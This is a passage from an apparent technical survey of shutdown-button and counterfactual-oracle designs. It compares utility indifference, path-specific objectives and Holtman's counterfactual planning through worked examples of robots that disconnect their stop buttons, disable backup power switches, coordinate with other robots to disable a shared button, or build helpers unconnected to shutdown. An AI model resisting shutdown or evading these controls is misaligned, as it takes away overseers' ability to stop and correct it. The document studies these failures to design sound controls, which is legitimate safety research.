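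The arm that presses the button after tails has a controlled direct effect of 0 compared with watching the coin. Utility indifference rates it 5 higher than watching, because conditioning on "no press" also selects the tosses that landed heads, which have higher utility.

Up to the constant factor ε, Taylor's die scores an action at q E[U(a, 0)] + (1 − q) E[U(a, 1)]. Subtracting the default action's score leaves

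q CDE(0) + (1 − q) CDE(1)

Olah and Taylor's rule takes its weights from the policy π that the agent actually follows. The score for switching to another policy π′ exceeds the score for keeping π by

Σ_m P(M = m | π) (E[U(π′, m)] − E[U(π, m)])

If π does not randomise and nothing else links the button to utility, this is the natural direct effect of the switch, with π as the default. The agent can settle on π only if no switch has a positive natural direct effect. For the robot, saving its work passes this test because switching to leaving the button alone has an effect of −1.2 and switching to disconnecting it has one of −2.2. Disconnecting fails because a disconnected button never stops the robot, and with a stop probability of 0, leaving the button alone would increase the robot's utility by 1.

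If the agent randomises, the rule no longer matches the natural effect, because it then draws the button's position separately from the action. The rule therefore assigns the mixed policy in the four-action paperclip game a value of 5, although the agent always gets 0.

The policy counterfactual and the path-specific objective use a default the designers choose in advance, so B = M(a₀) and the direct effect is the natural one. But the policy counterfactual uses the default value only to decide which reward applies, while the path-specific objective uses it wherever the mediator has an effect. The two agree for the wristband robot because the wristband affects only the reward. They differ for a stop button, which also physically halts the robot, because the policy counterfactual leaves that effect in place. Farquhar and colleagues point out that work on counterfactual reward functions avoids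 this complication by assuming the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world.

Pearl explains why default values can be more useful than fixed ones with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. Suppose the manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. The manufacturer has to switch off only the link from the drug to the headaches. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would give the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons. A path-specific objective likewise switches off only the link from the robot's action to the button, and people still press the button for reasons of their own, whereas a robot with utility indifference plans for a world in which nobody presses it.

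### The robot under each objective

The table shows how each objective scores the robot's three actions, assuming that a stop only determines which of an action's two payoffs applies. The weight is the probability that the objective assigns to the robot continuing to run.

| Objective | Weight on running | Leave alone | Disconnect | Save work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility | 1 if it disconnects the button, otherwise 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
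| Utility indifference | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Taylor's die, q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Taylor's die, q = 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Olah and Taylor's rule, for a robot that saves its work | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Policy counterfactual, default "leave alone" | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Path-specific objective, default "leave alone" | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Path-specific objective, default "disconnect" | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

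Disconnecting the button lowers the payoff by 1 whether or not the robot stops, so it scores 1 less than leaving the button alone under every objective except ordinary utility. The weight determines whether the robot also saves its work. If the designers choose "disconnect" as the default, the path-specific objective gives the same values as utility indifference, and the robot does not prepare for a stop.

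The die with q = 0.6 matches the path-specific objective exactly when the default is to leave the button alone. To see when this happens in general, split the path-specific score by what the button would have done under the default:

E[U(a, M(a₀))] = Σ_m P(M(a₀) = m) E[U(a, m) | M(a₀) = m]

Suppose that what the button would have done provides no information about the payoff U(a, m). The condition after the bar then makes no difference, and the score becomes

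Σ_m P(M(a₀) = m) E[U(a, m)]

This is the score under an override that holds the button up with weight P(M(a₀) = 0). The designers then need the default policy only to calculate that one number.

### When the robot sees a press coming

The match no longer holds if the robot can see signs of a coming press. Suppose that half the time a person is standing by the button when the robot chooses its action. A working button stops the robot with probability 0.7 if someone is there and 0.1 if nobody is, so the average is still 0.4.

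| What the robot sees | Objective | Leave alone | Disconnect | Save work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person by the button | Path-specific | 3 | 2 | 6.6 |
| Nobody there | Path-specific | 9 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Either | Override with weight 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 |

The path-specific robot saves its work when it sees the person and otherwise leaves the button alone, which earns it 7.8 on average. The robot with the fixed override always saves its work and earns 7.2, and neither robot disconnects the button.

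Pearl's general formula for the natural direct effect shows where they part. With w standing for the sign, it is

NDE(a) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_m P(M(a₀) = m | w) (E[U(a, m) | w] − E[U(a₀, m) | w])

The override replaces P(M(a₀) = m | w) with a weight that ignores w. Designers could fix this by using a weight of 0.3 when a person is there and 0.9 when nobody is, but they would need to know how likely a press is after each sign. The formula also requires that the agent's action does not affect the sign.

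A path-specific objective avoids one of the objections to causal indifference. In the paperclips and staples example, causal indifference makes the agent ignore a coin that predicts whether the button will be pressed. Under a path-specific objective, the default button responds to the same coin that the agent sees. Following the coin therefore scores 2.5, which is what it actually earns, while always making paperclips scores 1.5.

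The designers can lose this advantage if they simulate the default separately. Before the coin is tossed, the agent would then plan with a button position from a different toss, much as under causal indifference. Once the coin has landed, the button position again depends on the actual toss, because Farquhar and colleagues' default-policy baseline starts from the current state of the world, which includes the coin.

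### The oracle's answer as a direct effect

For an oracle, let W be what people read. W is the answer o if they see it and blank if they don't. Let F(w) be the value that the predicted quantity takes when people read w. The default is that nobody reads an answer, so the natural direct effect of o on its score is

NDE(o) = E[S(F(blank), o)] − c

where c is whatever score the designers assign to giving no answer. The counterfactual oracle's expected reward is

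E[I_E · S(F, o)] = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

Two conditions turn this into the direct effect:

- The world reacts to an erased answer exactly as it would to no answer. F is then F(blank) after an erasure, and the reward is P(E) · E[S(F(blank), o) | E].
- Erasures are random, so P(E) is the same for every answer and an erasure carries no information about F(blank). The reward is then P(E) · E[S(F(blank), o)], which equals P(E) · (NDE(o) + c).

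Since P(E) and c do not depend on the answer, the answer with the highest expected reward also has the greatest natural direct effect.

In the company example, profit is 6 if nobody reads the forecast. If the score is the negative squared error, the total effect of a published forecast is highest at the self-confirming answer of 10.5, while the direct effect is highest at 6.

Either condition can fail without the other. Suppose the profit when nobody reads the answer is 6 in quiet months and 10 in busy ones, and the oracle can't tell which of these equally common types of month it is in. If erasures happen only in quiet months, the oracle does best by answering 6, although an answer of 8 maximizes the direct effect. The condition on the world's reaction fails if people consult another oracle after an erasure, unless the default includes that consultation.

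The default also has to be that the answer is erased, which can differ from the question never being asked. If researchers commit to working on a problem for a year after an erasure, the oracle predicts the report they would write. If the default were that nobody asked, there would be no report to predict.

In a 2001 paper, Pearl considers a firm that wants to know whether it is worth concealing a decision from a competitor. He treats this as a question about the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. The counterfactual oracle is a close parallel, since an erasure conceals the oracle's answer.

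In 2019, a commenter in an online discussion of counterfactual oracles proposed using the natural direct effect as the objective, with the state of the world as the mediator and a null prediction as the default. This gives the same objective, because the state of the world under the default determines F(blank). But the choice of mediator affects which kind of direct effect is suitable. With W as the mediator, the natural and controlled effects are equal, because the default fixes what people read at "blank". The state of the world remains uncertain under the default, so using it as the mediator for a controlled effect would mean scoring the answer against one outcome picked by the designers.

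The commenter suggested choosing predictions at random, deciding at random whether anyone reads them, and recording each prediction, the state of the world and the prediction's accuracy. A random prediction would almost never be a dangerous message. The system would learn from these records and then choose the prediction with the greatest natural direct effect. The commenter thought this would make the zero rewards and shutdowns unnecessary, since the designers can write an objective that covers only the current question. It could also speed up learning, because once the true outcome of an unread episode is recorded, a known scoring rule can score every possible answer against it, whereas the original design rewards only the answer the oracle gave when an erasure occurs.

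### The twin diagram

An ordinary influence diagram of an oracle has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world and another from that state to the reward. It shows that the oracle could increase its reward by forecasting that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, if the forecast itself would bankrupt the company. To show a counterfactual oracle, the diagram also needs a node for the state that would have followed if nobody had read the answer.

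Tom Everitt and three colleagues at DeepMind added a counterfactual copy of the world in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, using the twin networks that Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994. The real world and its copy share their background causes, so a market crash unrelated to the oracle's answer happens in both.

The robot example can be drawn the same way. The robot's action affects the button in the real copy, while in the counterfactual copy the robot leaves the button alone. Utility depends on the real action and on whether the robot is stopped in the counterfactual copy. Both copies share the random variable ε that decides whether a working button stops the robot. The diagram then depicts E[U(a, M(a₀))], the path-specific objective for one decision. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues expected the oracle's solution to apply to incentive problems in many other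 settings.

### Planning in an edited world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman removes the same incentives by changing the model that an agent plans with. Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. The learning world is the agent's actual environment, where it records the results of its actions and learns to predict what happens next. The planning world is a simulation based on those predictions that the designers have deliberately changed. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real one.

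One of Holtman's agents stops when someone presses a button, when its time runs out, or when the utility it expects in the planning world exceeds a set limit. The limit is meant to stop an agent that is becoming too powerful. None of these stops exists in the planning world, so the agent always plans as if it will keep running. Its objective is a controlled direct effect with the baseline "no stop". With this design, the robot with the stop button would score its actions at 10, 9 and 8, as under utility indifference, and would not save its work.

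Another agent has a terminal through which people can send it a new reward function. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a function with a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. If its planning world is accurate, it takes over the terminal. Holtman edits the planning world so that all rewards depend on the function the terminal shows now. Taking over the terminal then brings no reward, so the agent makes paperclips. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this is a fixed-state baseline.

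The two methods cut the path at different places. In Holtman's planning world, the agent's actions still change what the terminal will show, but no reward depends on what it shows. Farquhar and colleagues' reduced graph instead removes the effect of the agent's actions on the delicate state, while rewards still depend on that state. If both methods use the same baseline, they give an action the same score.

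The terminal agent and the path-specific robot differ under Holtman's definition of indifference, which requires expected utility to stay the same whatever distribution one substitutes for a variable. The terminal agent passes this test for the terminal's future signals. The path-specific robot treats the stop as something it cannot influence, but it fails the test for the stop because saving its work has an expected utility of 7.2 when the stop probability is 0.4 and 8 when it is 0.

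Holtman also addresses the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually remove its stop button because the button limits its reward. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward function, and the button has no effect on that agent. The real agent carries out whatever the planning procedure selects. This reply depends on the design having a separate planning model that people can edit, which a system trained as a single network may not have.

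The agent can still have other reasons to control the button. Holtman imagines an agent that considers threatening people so that they help it make paperclips. If the planning world predicts people's behaviour well, the agent may find that threats work better once it has blocked access to the button. It might also take the terminal apart for scrap metal. The edit covers the stop and the terminal's signal, but the button and terminal still have other effects that the agent can use. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the paperclip factory and giving the agent a nearby source of metal that is easier to get.

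In the planning world of Holtman's counterfactual oracle, the screen that displays its answers is always blank, so the oracle maximises E[S(F(blank), o)] without any real erasures. Holtman suggests predicting how people would react to a blank screen from records of times when they received answers to other questions, because those answers told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

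This method grew out of an attempt to represent utility indifference in an influence diagram. Holtman had earlier built the terminal agent with a balancing term in its reward, like Armstrong's correction, and reports that this version behaves identically to the new one. But in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), the protected agent's influence diagram also fit the unprotected agent perfectly. A diagram shows which variables the reward depends on, and a balancing term cancels an effect numerically without removing an arrow. Holtman tried several notations before dropping balancing terms and using two diagrams.

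### Who cited whom

Taylor connected three of the stop-button designs in 2016. In Taylor's description, the die is a variant of utility indifference when q is very close to 1, and it is Olah and Taylor's rule when q is the actual probability that nobody presses the button.

The 2019 paper with the twin diagram cites Armstrong's work on oracles. Holtman's 2021 paper cites that work, the twin diagram, *Corrigibility* and Armstrong's 2015 paper on changing an agent's goals. It does not cite Taylor or Armstrong's original 2010 report, so its resemblance to Taylor's die is only in form.

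Farquhar and colleagues take their definition of a path-specific effect from Pearl's 2001 paper and present Taylor's rule as a special case of their framework. They do not cite Armstrong's 2010 report, *Corrigibility*, the 2017 paper on counterfactual oracles, the twin diagram or Holtman's work. They knew some of this work, since Everitt co-wrote both the twin-diagram paper and the path-specific paper, and Holtman thanks Carey for comments on drafts and Everitt for many discussions about incentives and indifference. They also cite the 2020 papers on decoupled approval and on learning reward functions, both of which relate their own methods to counterfactual oracles. The documented sources of path-specific objectives are therefore Pearl and Taylor. Path-specific objectives share mathematics with utility indifference and the counterfactual oracle, and there was personal contact between the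 researchers, but Farquhar and colleagues do not credit either design as a source.

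## Influence on the counterfactual event and on the baseline

An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing by changing the protected variable, because its score uses a baseline instead of the variable's real value. This protects the variable only if the agent can't change the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues give conditions that a baseline must meet, but they don't test the objective against the tricks that defeated earlier designs. The examples below with coins, robots and competing recommenders are new derivations from the published definitions. Results from papers are labelled with the papers' names.

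### Managing the news

Utility indifference can lead an agent to build an arm that presses its shutdown button if a coin lands tails. Suppose the agent has a path-specific objective instead, and its default action is to watch the coin. If the agent keeps running, heads is worth 10 and tails 0. A shutdown is worth 0, and people press the button with probability 0.4 however the coin lands. Building the arm then scores

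E[U(arm, M(watch))] = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3

Watching also scores 3. In this calculation, the button behaves as if the arm did not exist, so it stays up as often after tails as after heads. If building the arm would lower the score at all, the agent does not build it.

The trick returns if designers estimate the score from records of past episodes. They might take the probability of a press from episodes with the default action, and the average utility from episodes with the action they are scoring:

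Σ_m P(M = m | a₀) E[U | a, M = m]

The probabilities of a press are correct, but the average utilities are wrong. In episodes with an arm, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so the average utility without a press is 10 instead of 5. The table also includes the earlier lottery ticket, which loses 0.9 units on average, paired with a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins.

| Action | Score from the nested counterfactual | Estimate by conditioning |
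|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 3 | 3 |
| Build the arm | 3 | 6 |
| Buy no ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a ticket and build the device | −0.54 | about 600,000 |

The usual statistical remedy, comparing only episodes in which the coin landed the same way, fails here because no episode with an arm combines tails with an unpressed button. Designers could create such episodes with a rare random override like Taylor's die, which would sometimes hold the button up after tails. They could also set the button themselves in a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues' three baselines all work by intervening in a simulation, so they avoid the trick if the simulation is sound.

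*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes passive observation, active experimentation and a third kind of interaction based on counterfactuals. The path-specific objective is a counterfactual quantity, but the estimate from records uses only passive observation.

A learning algorithm can make a similar mistake even if no one writes down a conditional expectation. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a learner plays against its own past choices. If both past choices are equally likely, defecting earns 0 on average and cooperating earns −0.5. But a Q-learner tends to repeat itself, so it mostly sees defection after defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. Cooperating therefore looks better than it is, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating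 about 80% to 90% of the time, with no outer layer of training to encourage it. Context swapping corrected this by weakening the correlation between a learner's current action and the state it finds.

### Baselines the agent can reach

Farquhar and colleagues' baseline must not depend on anything downstream of the current action. Otherwise, there is a path from the action through the baseline to utility. Everitt and colleagues point out that an incentive to influence a variable corresponds to a natural indirect effect through that variable. Designers can therefore check a baseline by asking whether any action has an indirect effect on utility through the baseline.

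A baseline learned from recent data can fail this check. Suppose a company runs many robots with stop buttons, sets each day's baseline to the stop rate it recorded the day before, and reconnects all the buttons every night. The first day's baseline is 0.4. If the robots save their work on both days, each scores 7.2 a day, for a total of 14.4. If they disconnect their buttons on the first day, each scores 5, but the company records no stops. The second day's baseline is then 0, so leaving the button alone scores 10, for a total of 15. Robots that plan only for the current day have no reason to disconnect their buttons, but a training process that selects groups of robots by their scores over both days would favour disconnecting them on the first day.

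The robots could also spoil the record without planning to. A robot scores higher by saving than by leaving the button alone only if the baseline stop probability is above 0.25. If more than 37.5% of the records come from robots with disconnected buttons, the recorded stop rate falls below 0.25 and the robots no longer prepare for a stop.

Designers of real recommenders face a similar difficulty, because most of their data come from people whom earlier recommenders have influenced. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to estimate a baseline from such data. Their baseline is how people's preferences would change if they saw random recommendations. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, infer preferences from those choices using an assumed rule for how people choose, and then simulate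 random recommendations. This requires the model to make predictions for histories unlike those it was trained on. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that this will work if the records come from many different recommenders.

The tests used simulated users, whose true preferences were known. The model predicted the baseline fairly well but was less reliable at scoring recommenders against it. One recommender, trained in simulation only for long-term engagement, moved users far from the baseline. The model estimated that the items these users chose would be worth 1.48 to them under their baseline preferences, but the true figure was −1.83. For a recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts, the estimate was 4.41 and the true figure 4.43. The model therefore ranked the two correctly, though its estimate was much less accurate for the recommender that had moved users further.

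Using the agent's current policy as the default causes a different problem. If the baseline comes from a separate draw from that policy, as in decoupled approval, no single action affects it, so the robot has no reason to disconnect its button in any single decision. But the policy as a whole affects the baseline. A robot that always disconnects its button has a baseline stop probability of 0 and scores 9, while a robot that always saves its work scores 7.2. A learner that compares actions against its current baseline learns not to disconnect the button, but a process that compares whole policies by their scores would select the robot that disconnects it.

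Uesato and colleagues found that sampling the action the agent takes separately from the action it asks about does not always prevent tampering. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval converged to tampering when they left out a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

A current-policy baseline can also allow several stable outcomes, much as a question can have several self-confirming answers. Suppose readers come to prefer whatever a recommender usually shows them. Readers used to comedy click on comedies with probability 0.6 and dramas with probability 0.3. Readers used to drama click on dramas with probability 0.9 and comedies with probability 0.2. Whichever genre the recommender already shows, it scores best by continuing to show it, so the outcome depends on where training starts. If the designers instead fix comedy as the default, comedy scores 0.6 and drama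 0.3 wherever training starts.

With context swapping, a learner eventually returns to worlds it has influenced, and how much it gains depends on how long the influence lasts. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating affects only the next step, and by then the learner has moved to another copy. Changes in people's tastes can last much longer. If a change shrinks by 5% at each step, about 36% of it remains when the learner returns after 20 steps. This persistence, along with the growing differences between the copies, may help explain why context swapping worked in the dilemma but not in the recommendation simulation.

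The agent can't influence the baseline in Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual, because it can learn about the starting state but not change it. For example, checking a visitor's identification changes the probability that the visitor is an adult from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average probability over visitors stays at 0.5.

Such a baseline is hard to specify. Armstrong and colleagues warn that designers of an unriggable learning process must define a great deal rigorously in advance. If a child asks a parent which career to pursue, for example, the designers would have to define both "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

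### Accidents and resetting the baseline

In the ice-cream task, Farquhar and colleagues' agent never plans to push the person into the river, but it takes the short path after an accidental push because its baseline restarts from the current state at each decision. While planning, it treats the person as staying on the path, so it also has no incentive to choose a route that makes an accident more likely.

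When designers score a push during training, they have to value what follows it as if the person were still on the path. Reinforcement learning often values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the state that follows. Once the person is in the river, the agent values its situation at 10, because the short path is open. If the designers used that figure to score the push, the push would be worth 10, compared with 1 for the long path, and the agent would again have the full incentive to push.

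Resetting the baseline can also lead an agent to prolong a change it would never have started. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob normally rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100. If the system does nothing, he returns to normal at the next step.

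The paper considers a system that judges its actions by the preferences Bob would have if the system did nothing, and likens this objective to Farquhar and colleagues' approach. If Bob starts out normal and the baseline runs from that point, the system never shows him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. A system that replans from Bob's current state doesn't start showing them either. But if Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist for any reason, he now prefers to see another conspiracy theory, so this system shows him one. He remains a conspiracy theorist, and the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories at every later step.

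In another example, resetting helps. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that always judges by his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is, whereas a system that uses his current preferences stops encouraging him once he dislikes it.

Small side effects can also build up when the baseline resets. Suppose a reader's view starts at 0, they prefer articles one unit more extreme than their current view, and each article moves their view a tenth of the way towards the article's position. A recommender that resets its baseline to the reader's current view always recommends an article one unit beyond it, so the view moves by 0.1 each time and reaches 5 after 50 articles. A recommender that keeps the original view as its baseline recommends articles at 1 every time, so the reader's view never passes 1.

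Neither recommender has an incentive to change the reader's view, but only the fixed baseline limits the drift. The fixed baseline also makes the recommendations less accurate, because a reader whose view is close to 1 would prefer articles close to 2. Farquhar and colleagues want the baseline to match the start of each new decision, but in this example that allows the drift to continue.

Designers could keep some of the flexibility without allowing the drift by simulating the default policy from the beginning and including every outside event that really happened. If a stranger pushed the person into the river, the baseline would be "in the river", and the agent could take the short path. If the agent pushed them by accident, the baseline would still be "on the path", and the agent would take the long path even though the short one was clear. This requires a simulation that can separate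 the agent's effects from everyone else's over the agent's whole history.

### Two agents and one protected variable

When several agents influence the same variable, removing one agent's influence from its own baseline leaves the others' in place. Suppose two recommenders serve one reader, who again prefers articles one unit more extreme than their view. The reader's view is now the average of the positions x₁ and x₂ that the two recommenders show. Each recommender's default is a neutral article at 0, and its baseline is the view that the reader would have if it alone switched to the default. The first recommender's best choice is then

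x₁ = 1 + 0.5x₂

and the second's is x₂ = 1 + 0.5x₁. Both equations hold when each recommender shows articles at 2, which moves the reader's view to 2. If each recommender's baseline assumed that both of them showed neutral articles, both would choose 1 and the reader's view would be 1.

Two oracles with separate erasures have the same problem, because people still read one oracle's answer when the other's is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want a forecast for the case where both answers are erased. Similarly, the recommenders' designers would have to simulate both defaults at once. Oracles need a shared random draw for this. Recommenders need only a simulation, but each company would have to model its competitor's recommender well enough to simulate it.

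Agents can also gain by helping each other. Suppose one button stops two robots, and either robot can disconnect it by giving up 1 unit of its own output. Each robot's baseline is what the button would do if that robot left it alone and the other acted as it actually does. The table gives one robot's scores.

| What the other robot does | Leave alone | Disconnect | Save work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the button connected | 6 | 5 | 7.2 |
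| Disconnects the button | 10 | 9 | 8 |

A robot scores 1 less by disconnecting the button than by leaving it alone, whatever the other robot does. If each robot considers only what its own action causes, both save their work and score 7.2. But each would score 9 if both disconnected the button. Robots that expected each other to reason the same way might disconnect it, just as superrational oracles might each include the design of an AI that rewards the other. But an oracle does better by including the design if it expects the other to, whereas a robot does better by leaving the button alone even if it expects the other to disconnect it.

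The first robot could change this by offering the second 2.5 units to disconnect the button. If the second accepts, the first can leave the button alone and score 10 instead of 7.2, a gain of 2.8 before the payment. The second scores 5 instead of 7.2, a loss of 2.2, so the payment leaves both better off.

This deal works only if the first robot's baseline uses what the second robot actually did. That violates Farquhar and colleagues' condition, because the second robot's behaviour is a consequence of the first robot's offer. If the baseline instead uses what the second robot would have done without the offer, the stop probability stays at 0.4 and the first robot gains nothing from the deal.

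That correction rules out the payment, but both robots would still score 9 if they disconnected the button without making an offer. To remove this gain as well, the designers would need a baseline in which both robots leave the button alone. Saving would then score 7.2 and disconnecting 5, whatever the other robot did. Someone has to identify every agent that can affect the button, as with a shared draw for oracles.

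## Distorted bets, backup shutdown and successor agents

An agent that can't influence its baseline may still plan badly around its own shutdown. Causal indifference makes an agent ignore warning signs, accept losing bets and want to disable other ways of stopping it. The robot examples below are new derivations that apply Farquhar and colleagues' definition with a default-policy baseline. As before, leaving the button alone is worth 10 if the robot keeps running and 0 if it stops. In those two cases, disconnecting the button is worth 9 or −1, and saving its work is worth 8 or 6.

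### Signs of a coming press

In the earlier example, a robot with a default-policy baseline sees a person standing by the button, expects to be stopped, and saves its work, but a robot that uses causal indifference with a fixed weight ignores this warning.

The commenter who gave the coin-flip example on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* also wanted the sign to make the agent doubt its goal. The path-specific robot prepares for the stop but doesn't conclude anything about its goal.

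The robot prepares for shutdown even if it caused the warning sign itself. If a supervisor walks towards the button because the robot has knocked over a shelf, the baseline for the robot's next decision starts from the current state, in which the supervisor is already walking towards the button. A default-policy baseline therefore removes the problem of ignored warnings, although a fixed-state baseline of "still running" would bring it back.

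### Bets on the agent's own shutdown

Suppose an action raises the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9 and comes with a bet that wins 1 unit if nobody presses the button and loses 5 if someone does. The path-specific objective uses the chance of a press under the default action, so the agent values the bet at

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

Its real expected value is

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4

The agent accepts the bet, even if it correctly predicts that someone will probably press the button. The error of 4.8 is the 0.8 change in the chance of a press multiplied by the 6-unit difference between winning and losing.

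If an action doesn't change the chance of a button press, there is no error, so the path-specific robot turns down the bet that the agent with utility indifference wrongly accepted. It also turns down the bet that Taylor's agent wrongly accepted, because the robot's default button responds when people push it.

The order of events matters too. If someone offers the bet after the agent has taken the alarming action, the baseline includes the higher chance of a press, so the agent refuses. But if the agent accepts the bet first, someone can offer it 0.01 units to take the alarming action. The agent counts this as a gain of 0.01, although the action lowers the bet's real value by 4.8.

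The same mistake can happen without anyone offering a bet. Suppose replacing a wall is worth 1 unit, but stopping halfway leaves a hole worth -5. If the noise makes people 90% likely to press the button, starting the job is the same losing bet. To prevent this, designers would have to find every project that depends on being finished for its value and might alarm people enough to stop it.

### Other ways to stop the agent

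Taylor's backup problem arose because people could push the button and find that it didn't work. Under a path-specific objective, this doesn't happen as long as the agent's actions leave people's wishes unchanged. If people push the button with probability 0.4, the default button stops the robot with the same probability, and nobody needs a backup. Manipulating people into not resisting would use up 1 unit, lowering the robot's score from 6 to 5.

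The problem returns when the robot does something that would make people press the button. Suppose the robot earns 10 units by behaving well, in which case nobody presses the button. Misbehaving would earn 13 if nobody stopped it. In reality, people would see the misbehaviour and press the button, but the robot's score assumes that the button stays unpressed. If the robot misbehaves and the button stays unpressed, people cut the power half the time, so misbehaving scores 6.5. But if the robot can disable the power switch for 1 unit, misbehaving and disabling the switch scores 12. This is more than the 10 units for behaving well, so the robot does both.

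The designers could add the power switch to the protected variables. The table gives the robot's scores if they do this and people also have a third way to stop the robot, such as removing its battery.

| Protected variables | Other ways to stop the robot | Behave | Misbehave | Misbehave and disable one more way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Power switch | 10 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Button and power switch | None | 10 | 13 | 12 |
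| Button and power switch | Battery | 10 | 6.5 | 12 |
| People's wish to stop the robot | Any | 10 | 13 | 12 |

Protecting every way to stop the robot removes its reason to disable any of them, but it also removes the deterrent. The robot now misbehaves because its score is calculated as if nobody will stop it. People can still stop it, since all the devices work, but only after it has started to misbehave. If the designers miss one device, the robot has a reason to disable it.

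### The "Stop button" exchange

Protecting people's wish to stop the agent, as in the last row of the table, avoids having to list every device. The forum post *Stop button* proposes a design of this kind. Its utility function is

B_s + V_f

Here B is 1 if someone or something presses the button and the AI shuts down, and V is the AI's ordinary utility. B_s is B calculated as if people tried to press the button, and V_f is V calculated as if nobody tried. The AI trains in simulations of both cases. It has a reason to keep the button within reach, because locking it away would lower B_s.

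The post's author lists several drawbacks. The AI may build an elaborate system to watch for people who want to press the button, and it may keep people alive in terrible conditions so they can still express that wish. The threat of shutdown gives it no reason to please anyone, so any such reason has to be part of V. A commenter adds that the design depends on "a human wants to press the button" being easier to specify than other human wishes.

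Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, questioned the design at length, first asking what the AI would do after its own behaviour had alarmed people. It might reason that they wanted to stop it for ordinary reasons, not because of an outside intervention, and then shield the button. The author replied that training would include cases in which the AI had already given people reasons to object. If people already want to press the button, an intervention to make them want to press it has no effect, so training would still penalise a policy that locks the button away.

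Soares then suggested that the AI could frighten people to find out which case it was in. If they still didn't reach for the button, it would know that it should pursue V. The author admitted describing the training wrongly, and said that people's wishes in the simulations must never depend on the AI's behaviour. After several revisions, Soares summarised the idea as an AI that is certain that chance determines how much people want to shut it down over time, whatever it does. Such an AI sees no benefit in deceiving people about its goals. Soares could not find a flaw in this version in 30 seconds and counted that as progress.

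Soares and the author disagreed about whether training could produce such an AI. Soares expected a capable system to learn from everything else it observed that physical causes affect people. An exception for people's wishes would conflict with this, and the system might detect the difference once it met real people, whose wishes do respond to its behaviour. Good behaviour in training would then guarantee little. The author replied that a neural network can learn an exception that holds in every training episode. The author later admitted underestimating the problem, but thought the AI would usually shut down before it met many unfamiliar situations.

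Both accepted that the AI would make bad bets. Soares pointed out that anyone could win money from it by betting on whether people would want to shut it down once it started acting frighteningly. In the author's example, someone offers it $100,000 to do something very unsafe, provided nobody shuts it down. The AI considers a shutdown unlikely and agrees. The author suggested that the design might have to be combined with another.

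Soares still thought the proposal had the core of a good idea but was uncomfortable with an AI that acts on a false belief. The author answered that the belief isn't an arbitrary error, since the training process that selects it optimises the intended utility function and does not itself hold the belief.

How this dispute affects path-specific objectives depends on how designers train the agent. Soares's objection applies if they train it in a simulation where people never react to it. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommendation experiment, users reacted to the recommendations, and the baseline changed only how the researchers scored the recommenders for copying. A system trained this way can learn how people really react without earning a higher score by exploiting those reactions. The bets remain a problem because they depend on the score, not on what the system believes.

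### Successors that ignore the button

The post also warned that the design is "not stable under delegation". Soares described how the AI could exploit this by building a copy that isn't connected to the button and then pressing its own button. The AI would shut down as B requires, while the copy would continue to pursue V. The post treated this as a separate problem, to be solved by limiting the AI's overall impact.

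A path-specific objective gives an agent a reason to connect its helpers to the button only if its utility function counts their work after a press as harmful. A connected helper stops when someone presses the button. Suppose the robot builds a helper that produces 5 units if nobody presses the button, connecting it subtracts 0.1, and the default chance of a press is 0.4.

| Value of the helper's work after a press | Connected | Unconnected |
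|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 0 | 2.9 | 3 |
| −10 | 2.9 | −1 |

The middle row is like *Stop button*, where only the AI's own shutdown counts. If the baseline were "no press", as under utility indifference, a connected helper would score 4.9 in every row and an unconnected one 5, so the robot would never connect the helper.

Carey and Everitt treat causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective. They show that it stops agents from creating helpers that ignore shutdown, assuming a large penalty for failing to shut down, which corresponds to the last row. The designers still have to define shutdown so that it covers outsourced work. Carey and Everitt note that unplugging a system may do nothing if it has handed its work to other agents, and could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network. They write that the system would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly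 return control to its user.

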